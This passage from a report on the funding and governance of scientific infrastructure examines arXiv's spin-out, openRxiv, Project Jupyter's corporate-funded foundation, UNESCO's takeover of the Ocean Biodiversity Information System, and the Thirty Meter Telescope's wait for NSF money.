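Five of the first eight directors work for the founders, three for Cornell and two for Simons, and they hold all three offices. Ivan Oransky, who advises Simons on scientific publishing, is chair, Morrisett is secretary, and Cornell Tech's finance director is treasurer. The other three directors work in Tokyo, Trieste and Barcelona. The libraries that pay dues have no right to a board seat. Their staff can join a council that advises the chief executive, but the board makes the decisions. The first chief executive, Penelope Lewis, came from the physics publisher AIP Publishing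 and started in August (arXiv's announcement, in Library Technology Guides, 2026).

In September, arXiv announced $17.2 million from Simons Foundation International, a charity linked to the Simons Foundation, along with XTX Markets and the Siegel Family Endowment. Boboris (2026) wrote on arXiv's blog that the money covers three to five years and can pay for general operations as well as new technology. That makes it more useful for recurring costs than the earlier project grants. It comes to $5.7 million a year over three years, or $3.4 million a year over five. In May, Oransky had told Physics Today that arXiv had raised enough for its first three years and that Simons had committed to at least five years of support.

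The new organisation saves Cornell the cost of the deficits, but it has to replace services the university used to provide, such as accounting and human resources. For now its headquarters remain at Cornell Tech.

Some users objected to the $300,000 salary advertised for the chief executive. That is about 4.5% of what arXiv spent in fiscal 2025, which is not much for the head of an organisation of this size, but it might seem high to a librarian because it takes 120 fees of $2,500 to cover it. One critic argued that arXiv works better the less power it has as an institution, and expected the new body to rewrite its mission before long. Morrisett told Jones that he did not expect arXiv to introduce user fees, advertisements or sponsored content, but said it does need money to operate. If money runs short after 2031, the directors will be able to introduce any of these without the approval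 of Cornell, Simons or the libraries.

### The same move at bioRxiv and medRxiv

Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a private research institute in New York State, launched bioRxiv in 2013 and, with partners including Yale, medRxiv in 2019. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, became a major funder of bioRxiv in 2017 and of medRxiv in 2020.

The servers' managers worried about relying on so few funders. In 2023 the laboratory hired Invest in Open Infrastructure (IOI), a nonprofit that had also begun advising arXiv that year, to help find more. IOI's *Partnership with bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2024) describes an assessment of the servers' finances and a plan for approaching new funders. The search had some success. In IOI's *Infrastructure Spotlight* (2024), the servers' founders, John Inglis and Richard Sever, reported a major gift from the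 Sergey Brin Family Foundation and offers of support from eight institutions, including Stanford, MIT and France's national research centre, CNRS.

All of this happened while the servers still belonged to the laboratory, so they did not need a spin-out to attract a second foundation or the first paying universities. A spin-out may still make the next ones easier to persuade. IOI sells this kind of advice, so it has an interest in making the results look good, and it published no amounts.

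On 11 March 2025 the servers moved to openRxiv, a new nonprofit, with $16 million from CZI. In announcing the move, BMJ Group (2025), a medical publisher that helps run medRxiv, gave reasons much like arXiv's. An independent body would have no competing institutional goals, could adapt faster, and could give researchers and funders a say in its decisions. It could also raise money from many sources in its own name.

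The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) remained the main funder, and Scott Fraser, its vice president for science grant programmes, became chair of openRxiv's board. In Biohub's *Introducing openRxiv*, he said the aim was to make openRxiv something that belongs to the whole community "rather than a project of CZI or CSHL" (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory). He also said that nothing would change for researchers.

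A funder paying for a new organisation has good reason to watch it closely, and Fraser's seat may have reassured people that CZI was serious. But the chair of a nonprofit should want it to find other funders quickly, while a grant officer has to consider what his employer wants to pay for. Those interests could conflict if CZI decides to leave, or if another donor wants openRxiv to do something CZI dislikes.

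Since the launch, openRxiv has built up its management and kept looking for supporters. In August 2025 it promoted its interim chief operating officer, Tracy Teal, to chief executive. She had run two other nonprofits, and Inglis praised her fundraising experience in NISO's *OpenRxiv Board of Directors Appoints Inaugural CEO* (2025). *openRxiv Day* (Sever and Teal, 2025) describes a meeting openRxiv held that autumn alongside CZI's open science conference, which brings together scientists, technology experts and funders. openRxiv also accepts donations through its website.

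openRxiv's plans have also grown. *Preprints as research record* (Stein, 2026) describes how it wants to link each paper to its data, code, methods and reviews. This might attract funders who would not pay for routine upkeep, but it could also raise openRxiv's recurring costs, much as arXiv's project grants enlarged its budget without closing its deficit.

### Whether the foundations have left

Simons and CZI both still pay, so neither has exited. The hosts, Cornell and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, are the ones that stepped back, though Cornell kept half of the appointments to arXiv's board. Simons has become more involved. Its support rose from at most $350,000 a year under the first membership plan to an average of about $1.7 million a year from the 2023 gift alone, and it now appoints as many directors as Cornell does.

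A spin-out makes it easier for a foundation to leave. A new funder can pay arXiv directly and join its board without negotiating with Cornell, and if Simons left, arXiv would keep its staff, contracts and name. But in the short run arXiv depends more on the foundation, because Cornell no longer covers its deficits. Libraries may also wonder whether their $2,500 contributions matter when three donors have promised $17.2 million.

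Simons's five-year commitment and its right to appoint directors both run until about 2031, which would be a natural time for it to leave. Without large grants, arXiv would be about $5 million short each year if its costs, gifts and dues stayed at fiscal 2025 levels. The libraries can't fill that gap at current prices. Companies could, and they do much of the research in AI-related subjects, which are among the fastest-growing on the site. On its *Funding Support* page, arXiv suggests that companies give between $10,000 and $200,000. About 25 companies paying the top amount would cover the shortfall, but in fiscal 2023 arXiv's corporate sponsors gave a total of $20,000.

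## Corporate members for open software: Project Jupyter

Companies have given arXiv very little, but Amazon Web Services (AWS), Apple, Bloomberg, Google, Meta and Snowflake each hold a $150,000-a-year membership in the fund that supports Project Jupyter. Jupyter makes free software for scientific computing. Its best-known product, the Jupyter Notebook, is a document in which researchers can write and run code and keep the results beside the text and equations that explain them. Astronomers have used it to process images from the Hubble Space Telescope, and banks to model financial markets. The Moore Foundation's *$6M for UC Berkeley and Cal Poly* (2015) reported an estimate of well over a million users.

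Project Jupyter releases its code under an open licence, so anyone can use, copy, change or sell it without paying. Companies that don't pay get the same software on the same day as those that do. If the project began charging for new versions, anyone could carry on developing the last free one. Jupyter therefore can't reserve its software for paying members, as the Sloan survey can with new observations. It can instead offer companies a seat on the board that spends the money.

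### The foundations' grants

Jupyter grew out of IPython, a tool for working in the Python programming language. Fernando Pérez of the University of California, Berkeley, and Brian Granger of California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) led both projects. In 2012 the Sloan Foundation gave $1,156,626 over two years to develop the notebook, which the foundation's *University of California, Berkeley* described as an early prototype. Most of the people the grant paid for were developers. IPython announced that the money would cover three-quarters of Pérez's and Granger's time, a full-time lead engineer and a postdoc, among others. The grant also paid for an outreach coordinator and for notebooks that teachers could use in introductory statistics courses.

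In 2015 the Sloan Foundation, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and the Helmsley Charitable Trust pledged $6 million over three years. Half of it, $2,999,635, came from Helmsley, according to the trust's *Cal Poly Corporation*. The funders wanted to make it easier for people to work on notebooks together and turn them into web applications. Sloan also wanted its part to pay for a project manager and an interface designer.

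The joint grant averaged $2 million a year, and no single funder replaced it when it ended after three years. The Sloan Foundation gave another $1,684,036 in 2018, but its *California Polytechnic State University* shows that this was for handling sensitive data safely. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative later paid for accessibility, shared editing and some core support, according to 2i2c, a nonprofit that runs Jupyter services for researchers. When the first of that money arrived, NumFOCUS, the charity that then housed Jupyter, called opportunities to fund maintenance "unfortunately rare".

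By March 2024 Jupyter's leaders wanted a steadier income. They explained in their proposal (Project Jupyter, 2024) that grant income was uneven and that few people had time to apply for grants. Several things the whole project relied on had little or no funding, including its conference, its website, the engineering work behind each release and Binder, a free service that runs notebooks online. Jupyter also had no executive director. The leaders hoped to raise $1 million to $2 million a year.

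### From NumFOCUS to the Linux Foundation

Jupyter had no legal body of its own. Its fiscal sponsor was the charity NumFOCUS. A fiscal sponsor receives a project's money, signs its contracts and holds its trademarks, while the project's own leaders decide what to build. In Project Jupyter's *Discussion of Linux Foundation Proposal*, a former NumFOCUS president wrote that the charity had handled nearly $100 million for more than 100 projects in 12 years. He thought it had failed in one important way, by never raising enough to fund a large team of developers for long.

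Jupyter's leaders also wanted more help with contracts, accounts and events than NumFOCUS could give them. They had been hiring staff through Berkeley and Cal Poly, but those jobs offered no long-term career with the project. Starting a new charity would have been expensive. Moving to the Apache Software Foundation, which also hosts open software, would have required a new licence, name and way of making decisions.

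The Linux Foundation, a trade association that hosts nearly a thousand software projects, was willing to leave Jupyter's governance unchanged. It offered to have LF Charities, its charitable arm, hold Jupyter's trademarks, web addresses and grants. Corporate fees would go to a new fund inside the trade association, called the Jupyter Foundation. Despite its name, the fund has no endowment and is not a separate legal entity.

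Project Jupyter announced the move to LF Charities on 23 October 2024. The Jupyter Foundation followed on 19 November (Stokes, 2024, *Linux Foundation Announces Formation of the Jupyter Foundation*).

The Linux Foundation's *Directed Fund Participation Agreement* sets out three kinds of membership. Premier members pay $150,000 a year and initially commit to two years. General members pay between $5,000 and $50,000, depending on their number of employees. Approved charities, open software projects and government bodies can join free as associate members, as George Washington University (2026) did in April. Corporate members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which costs a company with 5,000 employees at least another $20,000.

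The Jupyter Foundation publishes its budget only as percentages, but its membership fees allow a rough estimate of its income. Six premier members should bring in $900,000 a year. General members have one seat on the board and would get a second if there were ten of them, so there are probably nine at most, paying no more than $450,000 in total. That puts membership income between $900,000 and $1.35 million a year, near the bottom of the range Jupyter's leaders had hoped for and well below the $2 million a year that the three foundations once paid. The Linux Foundation keeps 9% of the first million and 6% of anything above it.

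Premier members that joined at the launch are committed for two years, until about November 2026. After that, their membership renews each calendar year unless they give notice by 1 December.

### Who controls the money and who controls the software

The two councils that ran Jupyter before the companies joined still run it. The Executive Council has overall responsibility for the project. The Software Steering Council, made up mostly of people from Jupyter's component projects, handles technical proposals that affect several of them. The Jupyter Foundation added a Governing Board, on which the companies sit.

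| Body | Who sits on it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Governing Board | One person per premier member, one to three for the general members, and the whole Executive Council | How to spend membership fees |
| Executive Council | Six people chosen in project elections | Grants and gifts held by LF Charities, and the project as a whole |
| Software Steering Council | Representatives of component projects and standing committees | Technical decisions that affect the whole project |

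The Executive Council has delegated technical decisions but remains ultimately responsible for them. Council members therefore have a say over both money and software, while the companies' representatives vote only on money. Both councils must approve any change to the project's governance, and the Governing Board has no vote. The Linux Foundation holds the cash and has final authority over how the fees are used.

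The companies have a narrow majority on the Governing Board, with seven votes (six premier members and one general representative) to the Executive Council's six. Project Jupyter's *Jupyter Foundation* lists only five council members on the board, but the charter gives all six a seat. Apple also employs one of those six, so it has two people on the board, the most any company may have. One of them is the board's chair.

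This majority will grow if the fundraising succeeds, because each new premier member adds a company vote and the council stays the same size. Jupyter hoped to recruit two more premier members in 2026, which would give companies nine of 15 votes. Changing the charter requires a two-thirds vote of the whole board and the Linux Foundation's consent, so the council can block a change on its own until companies hold 12 seats, five more than they have now.

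### Why companies pay

Many companies have built Jupyter into their own products. Posit (2026), which makes software for data scientists, announced its membership in June and gave this as its reason for joining. It had already relied on Jupyter for years, so dependence alone was clearly not enough to make it pay. The Jupyter Foundation says its members want software reliable and safe enough to use in their own products. A company could fix faults in its own copy, but it would have to repeat the work with each new release and would still need Jupyter's maintainers to keep everyone else's versions compatible.

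The small number of large beneficiaries also helps, as Olson's account would predict. A fee of $150,000 is trivial for Apple or Google, and if one of them refused to pay, the fund would lose a sixth of its income from premier members. A university department that refused would save a larger share of its budget and make less difference to Jupyter.

Membership also offers influence and reputation. Premier members help decide which work to fund, and they meet the people who run the project. According to minutes from Project Jupyter (2026), the Executive Council discussed in March 2026 how to fit its own members' volunteer work to their employers' interests, citing Snowflake's interest in hiring and reputation as an example.

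It is less clear that companies need a trade association before they will pay. Jason Grout, then on the Executive Council, argued that a trade association makes it much easier for companies to promise large sums over several years. Carol Willing, a longtime contributor, pointed out that the Python Software Foundation, an ordinary charity, already took money from Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Bloomberg, though she did not compare the amounts with what companies give trade associations.

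### What the fees leave unpaid

In its plan for 2025, the Jupyter Foundation set aside 25% of its budget each for technical work, events and building its community of contributors, and 10% for administration. It left the other 15% unassigned. On the estimate above, technical work would get about $225,000 to $340,000 a year before the Linux Foundation's charge. That would pay for perhaps one or two experienced engineers, but it has to cover maintenance, security, accessibility and new AI features across about ten component projects.

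Events can use up money quickly. The Jupyter Foundation was responsible for any shortfall in the conference's income, and in July 2025 its board cut the attendance target from 700 to 400 to reduce costs (Jupyter Foundation minutes, 2025). By March 2026 Jupyter had allocated $262,000 to workshops, about as much as the estimated budget for all technical work. Workshops can bring in new maintainers, but someone still has to review their code afterwards.

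It is hard to get companies to do routine maintenance, even when they lend engineers. The Executive Council noted in June 2026 that corporate contributors often work in short bursts, while software needs attention for years. The Jupyter Foundation says a lack of time and tools leads to unfinished repairs that burn out maintainers. JupyterHub lets an institution provide notebooks to many users, and *Where We’re Going*, a report based on interviews about it, recommended reducing the load on a few key people. Neither the foundation nor the report gives the number of unpaid hours, so it is impossible to say how much of the maintenance gap the members' fees have closed.

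The new fund has also created more work for the volunteers it was supposed to help. In early 2025, the board and the Executive Council together held about ten meetings a month. Chris Holdgraf, who sits on both, wrote that dealing with the Jupyter Foundation had taken "a lot more work" than expected (*Chris update for July 2025*). The board chose its first grants to maintainers and component projects that autumn (*Chris update for September/October/November 2025*). In June 2026, the Executive Council still had no standard way to pay out approved money.

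An executive director could take over much of this, but Jupyter was still looking for one in July 2026, more than two years after its leaders had called the post essential. Meanwhile, Grout was working about ten hours a week as a paid community manager, whose duties included retaining members and helping to find a director.

The writer Nadia Asparouhova has warned that software foundations can drift into "fundraising for the sake of fundraising". One of the Jupyter Foundation's three funding priorities is to develop its membership. This is reasonable for an organisation that depends on annual fees, but money spent on keeping members happy can't go to maintenance.

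### Whether the members steer the project

Some contributors feared that companies would use money to steer Jupyter towards their own needs. Sylvain Corlay, who ran a small software firm, QuantStack, and was on NumFOCUS's board, objected that Jupyter would be selling seats to corporations when people had always taken part as individuals. Willing expected a trade association to put its members first, and worried that their priorities would overshadow research and teaching. Universities have some reason to share that worry, since associate members get no seat on the board.

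Grout had worried about this too. He replied that the Linux Foundation had insisted on a "hard wall" between funding and technical direction, and that companies would have to influence the software the same way as everyone else, by taking part in the work. The rules mostly match what he said. Companies can vote on how to spend their fees, but a premier membership doesn't buy a vote on the Software Steering Council or control over grants from other donors.

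A company can still influence the project without breaking these rules. In early 2026 the JupyterHub team proposed a policy on code written with AI, and some members of the Executive Council thought it too restrictive. One of them warned that member companies might give less if Jupyter seemed hostile to AI, though the minutes do not show any company asking for a different policy. The council eventually decided to find out what contributors thought and to leave the wording to JupyterHub.

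Companies also choose which projects their engineers work on. Apple and AWS supplied people for Jupyter AI, which adds AI assistants to notebooks. Accessibility, which had been one of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's priorities, attracted less help. In July 2026, the Executive Council considered closing the separate accessibility group because little was happening there, though it wanted the work to continue in some form. The council had also noticed that companies mostly took part in JupyterLab, the main notebook interface, and academics in JupyterHub and Jupyter Book, a publishing tool.

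At least one company's representative wanted the board to hold back. Celeste Horgan of Snowflake said at a July meeting that the "community should drive the community", according to Project Jupyter's *Community Committee Meeting* (2026).

If the safeguards fail, Jupyter's councils can vote to leave the Linux Foundation. Under its agreement with NumFOCUS, Jupyter could leave with all its assets after 60 days' notice. According to the 2024 proposal, the Linux Foundation has a record of releasing projects that ask to leave, and Jupyter's assets could move to another charity. Contributors would be free to take the code in any case, but they would need the Linux Foundation's cooperation to keep the name.

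## Takeover by an intergovernmental agency: the Ocean Biodiversity Information System

Project Jupyter raises money from companies that build its software into their products. A database of marine life has few customers like that, but governments need such a database to manage fisheries and protect habitats, so a public agency looks like a natural owner. The Sloan Foundation supported the Ocean Biodiversity Information System (OBIS) for ten years. In June 2009, the member states of the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, the part of UNESCO that deals with the sea, agreed to take it over.

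The commission still runs OBIS from an office in Ostend, Belgium. But its member states have never provided enough money for the work, and most of the staff depend on short-term grants.

### The Census of Marine Life

OBIS holds records of where and when people have found marine species, from bacteria to whales. A record may come from an old scientific article, a tagged animal or traces of DNA in seawater. A single survey usually covers a small area and a few species. Combining thousands of surveys lets researchers map where a species lives and helps governments decide where to put protected areas. Anyone can search and download the records for free.

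OBIS began in 2000 as the data arm of the Census of Marine Life, a ten-year effort to find out what lives in the ocean, where, and in what numbers. Scientists from more than 80 countries took part. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Progress and Status of the Ocean Biogeographic Information System, 2013* (2013) put the Census's total cost at $650 million. National funders paid for much of the fieldwork, and the Sloan Foundation helped connect the projects.

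Rutgers University in New Jersey housed OBIS's small central office. Fifteen regional centres, supported by their own institutions, collected data from their parts of the world. By November 2008 OBIS had 16 million records.

### Looking for a successor

The Census had a fixed end date of 2010, and Sloan's money for OBIS was due to end with it. In April 2008 the head of the commission's secretariat suggested to OBIS's board that the commission might host OBIS. This left more than two and a half years to arrange a handoff, within the two to three years that the MacArthur Foundation's guide allows for an exit.

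That November, experts from both sides met in Ostend to compare the options. A cooperation agreement would have been the simplest, but OBIS would still have had to find its own money. The experts preferred to make OBIS a separate programme of the commission, which would give it more visibility and independence. The commission's existing data programme, the International Oceanographic Data and Information Exchange, later argued for taking OBIS in, which would require fewer new committees and cost less.

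According to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Workshop on Collaboration Between IOC and OBIS* (2009), the experts heard that UNESCO was very unlikely to provide a permanent post in time. They still decided to leave the question of money until they had settled the others, because an attractive proposal would be more likely to win support.

Geoffrey Holland, a former chairman of the commission, then wrote a business plan for the member states, *Ocean Biogeographic Information System (OBIS) Programme Proposal* (Holland, 2009). He put Sloan's contribution at $500,000 in 2009, $250,000 in 2010 and nothing after that. He estimated the full cost from 2011 at about $740,000 a year, including office space and services from the host. The table compares his plan for 2012 with what the commission had obtained by mid-2013.

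| Expected source | Planned for 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Host institution, in kind | $300,000 | Rutgers could not afford a project office, so OBIS moved to an existing one in Ostend |
| Voluntary fund for member states | $237,000 | Three countries gave money in 2010, but an appeal in 2012 raised nothing |
| Other outside support | $170,000 | A European Union project paid for a manager |
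| The commission's regular budget | $35,000 | The budget for 2010–2011 included $5,000 a year |

The commission's regular budget was to provide less than 5% of the planned support. Nearly all the rest depended on a host, voluntary payments or donors that nobody had yet found.

The member states of the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission adopted OBIS in June 2009 and placed it inside the existing data programme. The commission's *OBIS (Ocean Biogeographic Information System) Strategy and Work plan Meeting* (2010) reproduces their resolution, which kept OBIS's name and identity but did not commit any country to contribute a particular sum. Instead, the member states urged one another to contribute money and asked the secretariat to set up a voluntary fund, create a post with outside money and request a permanent one from UNESCO.

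### From Rutgers to Ostend

Five months later, OBIS's managers estimated that they needed about $500,000 a year for core work. The $5,000 from UNESCO's regular budget would cover 1% of this. Their computing manager was about to leave, and they were keeping a data manager partly by selling her time to other projects.

At the same meeting, OBIS's managers and advisers concluded that information management was "not a fundable activity in its own right". They drafted proposals on subjects such as invasive species, fishing and climate change, hoping that donors would fund them and that the overheads would help support the database.

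Rutgers had offered to continue providing offices and internet access. Australia, Brazil and Canada contributed in 2010, and the commission used their money to keep OBIS's director, Edward Vanden Berghe, working through a contract with the university. The NSF also gave Rutgers an emergency grant. According to the grant's record on Grantome, the money was to keep OBIS running while the commission took over.

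Rutgers then found that it could not afford to set up the project office. The commission moved OBIS's management to its data office in Ostend, which the Government of Flanders had hosted since 2005. Ward Appeltans became the manager in May 2012. Rutgers was supposed to keep providing technical support, but Vanden Berghe left and the university asked to end the contract that August.

The new office was smaller than the member states had intended. They had wanted a senior official to lead OBIS, with a data manager and a computing specialist supplied by the host. Appeltans's post was at a lower grade, and iMarine, a 30-month European Union project, paid for it. The commission hired a junior data manager a year later, but expected to run out of money for the team in May 2014.

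Sloan's funding had ended about 17 months before Appeltans started. OBIS survived that gap on money from three governments and the NSF, none of which had agreed to support it permanently.

### Adoption without appropriation

The commission's member states had declared that "governments should assume the responsibility for the continuing success of OBIS". In May 2012 the secretariat wrote to ask them for voluntary contributions, and a year later it had received none.

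The commission had 136 member states in 2008, so the $237,000 that Holland had hoped to raise from the voluntary fund would have cost each of them about $1,740 a year, less than many libraries pay arXiv. But every country could use OBIS whether it paid or not, so a government had the same reason as the library director in the earlier example to leave the cost to others.

Joining an intergovernmental body did little to prevent free riding on OBIS, because the commission asked for voluntary payments. A public successor is supposed to solve this problem by making its members pay. UNESCO charges its members dues, and a country cannot simply choose which programmes its dues will support. If UNESCO had put OBIS's core costs into its regular budget, every member that paid its dues would have contributed.

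In 2009 the commission's members could adopt OBIS as part of the commission's work, but they could not authorise spending a particular amount of UNESCO's money on it over a particular period. UNESCO's General Conference sets the regular budget every two years, and the commission has to compete with UNESCO's other programmes for a share.

Before the vote, Holland had written that extra staff and money from UNESCO were unlikely, and that once adopted, OBIS might "atrophy over the years from lack of support" unless member states made lasting commitments. He advised countries to specify how much they would give and when, but the members adopted OBIS without settling either.

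The United States stopped paying its UNESCO dues in 2011, after UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member. In 2013 UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission saw little chance of substantial regular funding for OBIS while the United States withheld its dues.

UNESCO eventually paid for OBIS's manager from its regular budget. In 2023, the year the United States rejoined UNESCO, the commission's members asked for a second permanent post, and UNESCO included it in the 2024–2025 budget. The commission advertised the job in January 2024 and recommended a candidate, but it did not control the hiring, and UNESCO's director-general declined to make the appointment. A hiring freeze followed, and the funded post was still empty in October 2025.

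### The budget in 2025

OBIS's finances became much worse in 2025. The United States was reviewing its membership of UNESCO and was due to provide 22% of the agency's budget. In case the money did not arrive, UNESCO froze 30% of its regular programme budgets that April. It froze 84% of OBIS's operating budget, leaving $23,980 of the original $150,000.

The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *OBIS Executive Committee (EC-OBIS), Seventh Session* (2025) lists cuts to OBIS's budget. The allocations of $45,000 for bringing network members together, $10,000 for long-term storage and related costs, and $5,000 for a shared JupyterHub all fell to zero. The allocation for a community engagement officer fell from $50,000 to $15,000. Subscriptions to communication services were the only item to increase, by $480.

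The operating budget does not include the manager's salary, for which OBIS budgeted $190,000. With the salary included, UNESCO's core support was still about $214,000 after the cut. This was less than half of the $500,000 a year that OBIS's managers had wanted in 2009, before adjusting for inflation.

OBIS had also raised $412,000 in project funding for 2025, mostly from the European Union. UNESCO's central services took 25% of this ($103,000) as overhead, more than four times OBIS's remaining operating budget. In 2009, OBIS's managers had hoped that project overheads would support the database, but much of that money was now going to UNESCO. Central services do have costs, such as handling contracts and accounts. The commission's members have asked for an agreement with UNESCO on recovering some of the charge.

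By October 2025 OBIS had 11 staff, but only one had a permanent post. According to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *IODE Steering Group for OBIS (SG-OBIS), Thirteenth Session* (2025), two others had project appointments, seven were consultants and one was a part-time administrator paid by Flanders. European projects paid for most of the temporary staff. OBIS had to find project money even for its data manager, whose work the whole service relies on.

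Project grants help OBIS by paying for people who answer users' questions, train data providers and work out how to handle new kinds of data, including DNA. But each project has its own deliverables. One stakeholder officer worked entirely on a European project, and the permanent manager had to supervise and administer many of the grants. In mid-2025 he was also helping to run the Ostend office after its head retired. OBIS's executive committee warned that projects could distract from core work.

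OBIS has also gone back to private donors for funding. In June 2025 it signed a three-year contract with the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, to collect DNA samples at 25 marine sites from 2026 to 2028. The contract pays for two full-time scientists and two half-time posts. Minderoo is paying for a particular project, so the contract does not replace Sloan's general support.

The steering group, made up of the managers of the regional and specialist centres, has set up a working group on fundraising. One proposal is to ask several donors for €20,000 to €40,000 a year each, for three years. Ten donors giving €30,000 each would provide €300,000 a year, enough for a couple of core staff. But under the plan, each gift would be earmarked for a specific use, so OBIS would still need donors willing to choose routine work.

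### What happens at the end of 2026

The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO again at the end of 2026. UNESCO has based its 2026–2027 budget on two members leaving, and it plans to collect 22% less in dues in the second year than in the first.

UNESCO has promised the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission at least 3% of its regular budget, but that budget is shrinking. The commission's *Revised Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2026) allots $6.0 million for everything except staff over the two years if the departing members pay their dues for 2026, and $3.9 million if they do not. The commission had budgeted $9.0 million for the previous two years. Both versions keep the same number of permanent posts, which may protect OBIS's manager but leaves less money for the work.

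The agreement under which Flanders hosts the Ostend office also expires on 31 December 2026. In 2025 the commission's members decided it should be renewed, provided the Flemish government agreed. In January 2026 the steering group's co-chairs, Tattersall and Lear (2026), were still asking for news of the renewal. The group planned to meet in Ostend from 11 to 16 November, according to OceanExpert's *Fourteenth session of the IODE Steering Group for OBIS*.

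Losing Flanders could do more damage than losing the American dues. Flanders has supported the Ostend office for 20 years, and OBIS would have to find another host while UNESCO was making cuts. Project funding is also an immediate problem, because three of the five European projects that were paying OBIS's staff in October 2025 were due to end by 30 November 2026.

### Whether the handoff worked

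Despite all this, OBIS has grown. It had 32 million records in October 2011 and, according to Tattersall and Lear, added 40 million more in the roughly ten months before January 2026. They also found 169 peer-reviewed papers from 2025 that cited it. In 2013, Google Scholar found about seven papers a month that referred to OBIS, about half the 2025 rate, although the two counts may not be comparable.

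OBIS has also gained a role in international treaties. Between 2011 and 2013 it advised countries on identifying important marine areas under the Convention on Biological Diversity. The convention's current global framework uses OBIS as a complementary indicator for two of its targets. OBIS can supply data and tools for the High Seas Treaty, which came into force in January 2026. Being part of the United Nations probably helped OBIS get this work, but the work has not brought it secure core funding.

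The commission deserves only part of the credit for the growth. The regional centres collect much of the data and pay their own costs, which Holland estimated at well over $1 million a year in 2009. European projects have paid for many of the people who process the data, and Amazon Web Services now pays for downloads.

The records would probably have survived without the takeover, because several copies of the database existed and people could still have reached the data through the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a larger database that also covers life on land. Holland described a "hibernation" option in which OBIS had no central staff, but he expected the marine network to lose momentum. The commission's main achievement was to keep a central team working with that network.

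On balance, the handoff was better than closing OBIS's office, but it did not give OBIS the security that its board expected from joining an intergovernmental agency. OBIS has spent most of the years since 2010 looking for its next grant. A project with a weaker network or a less generous host might have closed.

Sloan gave plenty of notice, reduced its payments gradually and stopped when it had said it would, all of which should make an exit easier. Governments had little reason to expect Sloan to rescue the system, but most still did not contribute. They may have expected somebody else to step in, and the NSF, Flanders and the European Union did.

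Sloan might have got more from the member states by making part of its last two years of support depend on their contributions. It could, for example, have offered to match the first contributions to the voluntary fund, as the Simons Foundation did with arXiv's library dues. The $250,000 Sloan gave in 2010 was slightly more than the fund was supposed to raise each year. But withholding that money would have been risky, because OBIS needed it for salaries.

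With an endowment, OBIS would not have had to appeal for funds every year. At a yearly return of 4%, $12.5 million would have covered its core annual budget of $500,000. That is about 2% of what the Census cost, but the money for the Census came from many funders, and most of it was for research.

Before relying on any public successor, whether an ocean commission or an AI institute, a founder should find out which budget will pay for the facility, who votes on that budget and who can block hiring. OBIS's founder could have learned most of this from Holland's plan, 18 months before its funding ended.

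## Waiting for a public funder: the Thirty Meter Telescope

Governments at least agreed to take over OBIS, though they gave it too little money. The founders of the Thirty Meter Telescope (TMT) have hoped since 2003 for a large contribution from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), but NSF has never agreed to help build it.

The telescope would have a main mirror 30 metres wide, made of 492 segments. Its partners want to build it on Maunakea, a mountain on Hawaii Island. They had spent $700 million by 2024, including on parts made elsewhere, but construction on the mountain has been stalled since protesters blocked it in 2019.

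### The plan and its price

The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation paid for much of the early work and expected others to pay for most of the rest. In Physics Today's *Moore for Giant Telescope* (2003), the Caltech astronomer Richard Ellis said he hoped the first gift, $17.5 million for planning, would "leverage" money from NSF and others. The foundation later paid $50 million of the $79 million design phase. It then promised another $200 million over nine years for development and construction, according to TMT's *Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation Commits $200 Million Support*. Caltech and the University of California shared that gift equally and expected to add $100 million.

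Canadian universities were already helping to develop the design, and Japan, India and China joined later. Much of what these countries promised was hardware. For example, Japan is supplying the telescope's structure and the glass for its main mirror, and Canada is supplying the enclosure.

The cost kept rising, so Moore's $250 million covered less and less of it.

| Date of estimate | Cost of the telescope | Share that $250 million would cover |
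|---|---|---|
| 2003 | about $700 million | 36% |
| 2010s | about $1.2 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $3.9 billion | 6% |

The middle estimate comes from Philanthropy Roundtable's *World's Most Powerful Telescope*, which contrasted the privately funded TMT with NASA's Webb telescope, then nine years late and far over budget. The TMT's estimated cost has since more than tripled.

NSF's *US ELT External Evaluation Panel Report* (2024), by five outside experts on large projects, listed $1.7 billion committed by the partners, $300 million sought from new partners, and $1.6 billion expected from NSF. These amounts total $3.6 billion, and the panel described a further gap of $300 million, which implies a cost of $3.9 billion. Without new partners, the project would be $600 million short even with NSF's money. Honolulu Civil Beat's *The Thirty Meter Telescope Is Still Alive for Now* (2026) gave a lower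 estimate of $3 billion, of which about $1 billion was missing.

The telescope would also cost about $60 million a year to run, and this would rise over its planned 50-year life. The panel advised NSF to expect to pay the same share of operating costs as of construction costs. At 41%, that would be about $25 million a year.

### The search for public money

Every ten years, a committee of the US National Academies sets priorities for American astronomy. The top ground-based priority in the survey for the 2020s was a programme of two extremely large telescopes, the TMT and the 25-metre Giant Magellan Telescope (GMT), planned for Chile. The survey recommended that NSF spend no more than $1.6 billion on the programme. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the survey warned that the biggest risk for both projects was the gap between what their partners had promised and what the projects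 needed.

In early 2024 the National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies, recommended that the agency spend no more than that $1.6 billion on the telescopes. The resolution, which Hawaii Free Press reposted, cited the same gap and the needs of other sciences. Each telescope needed about $1.6 billion from NSF, so the cap would cover only one. *ASTRO 2020* (2026), from Senator Kelly's office, argues that the Board voted without up-to-date figures on the partners' commitments, and that Congress should pay for both telescopes without cutting NSF's other work. TMT responded to the Board by valuing its partners' commitments at $2.0 billion. China's withdrawal early that year may explain why the panel later counted only $1.7 billion.

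In its fiscal 2026 budget request, NSF chose the GMT, citing "the unaffordability of continuing funding two different multi-billion dollar telescopes" (quoted in Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2025). In June 2025, NSF moved the GMT into its final design phase, which a project must pass before NSF will consider paying for construction. This was at no cost to NSF, according to slides from the National Academies. AIP's *The Week of June 2, 2025* (2025) noted that NSF had not committed to seeking construction money for the GMT.

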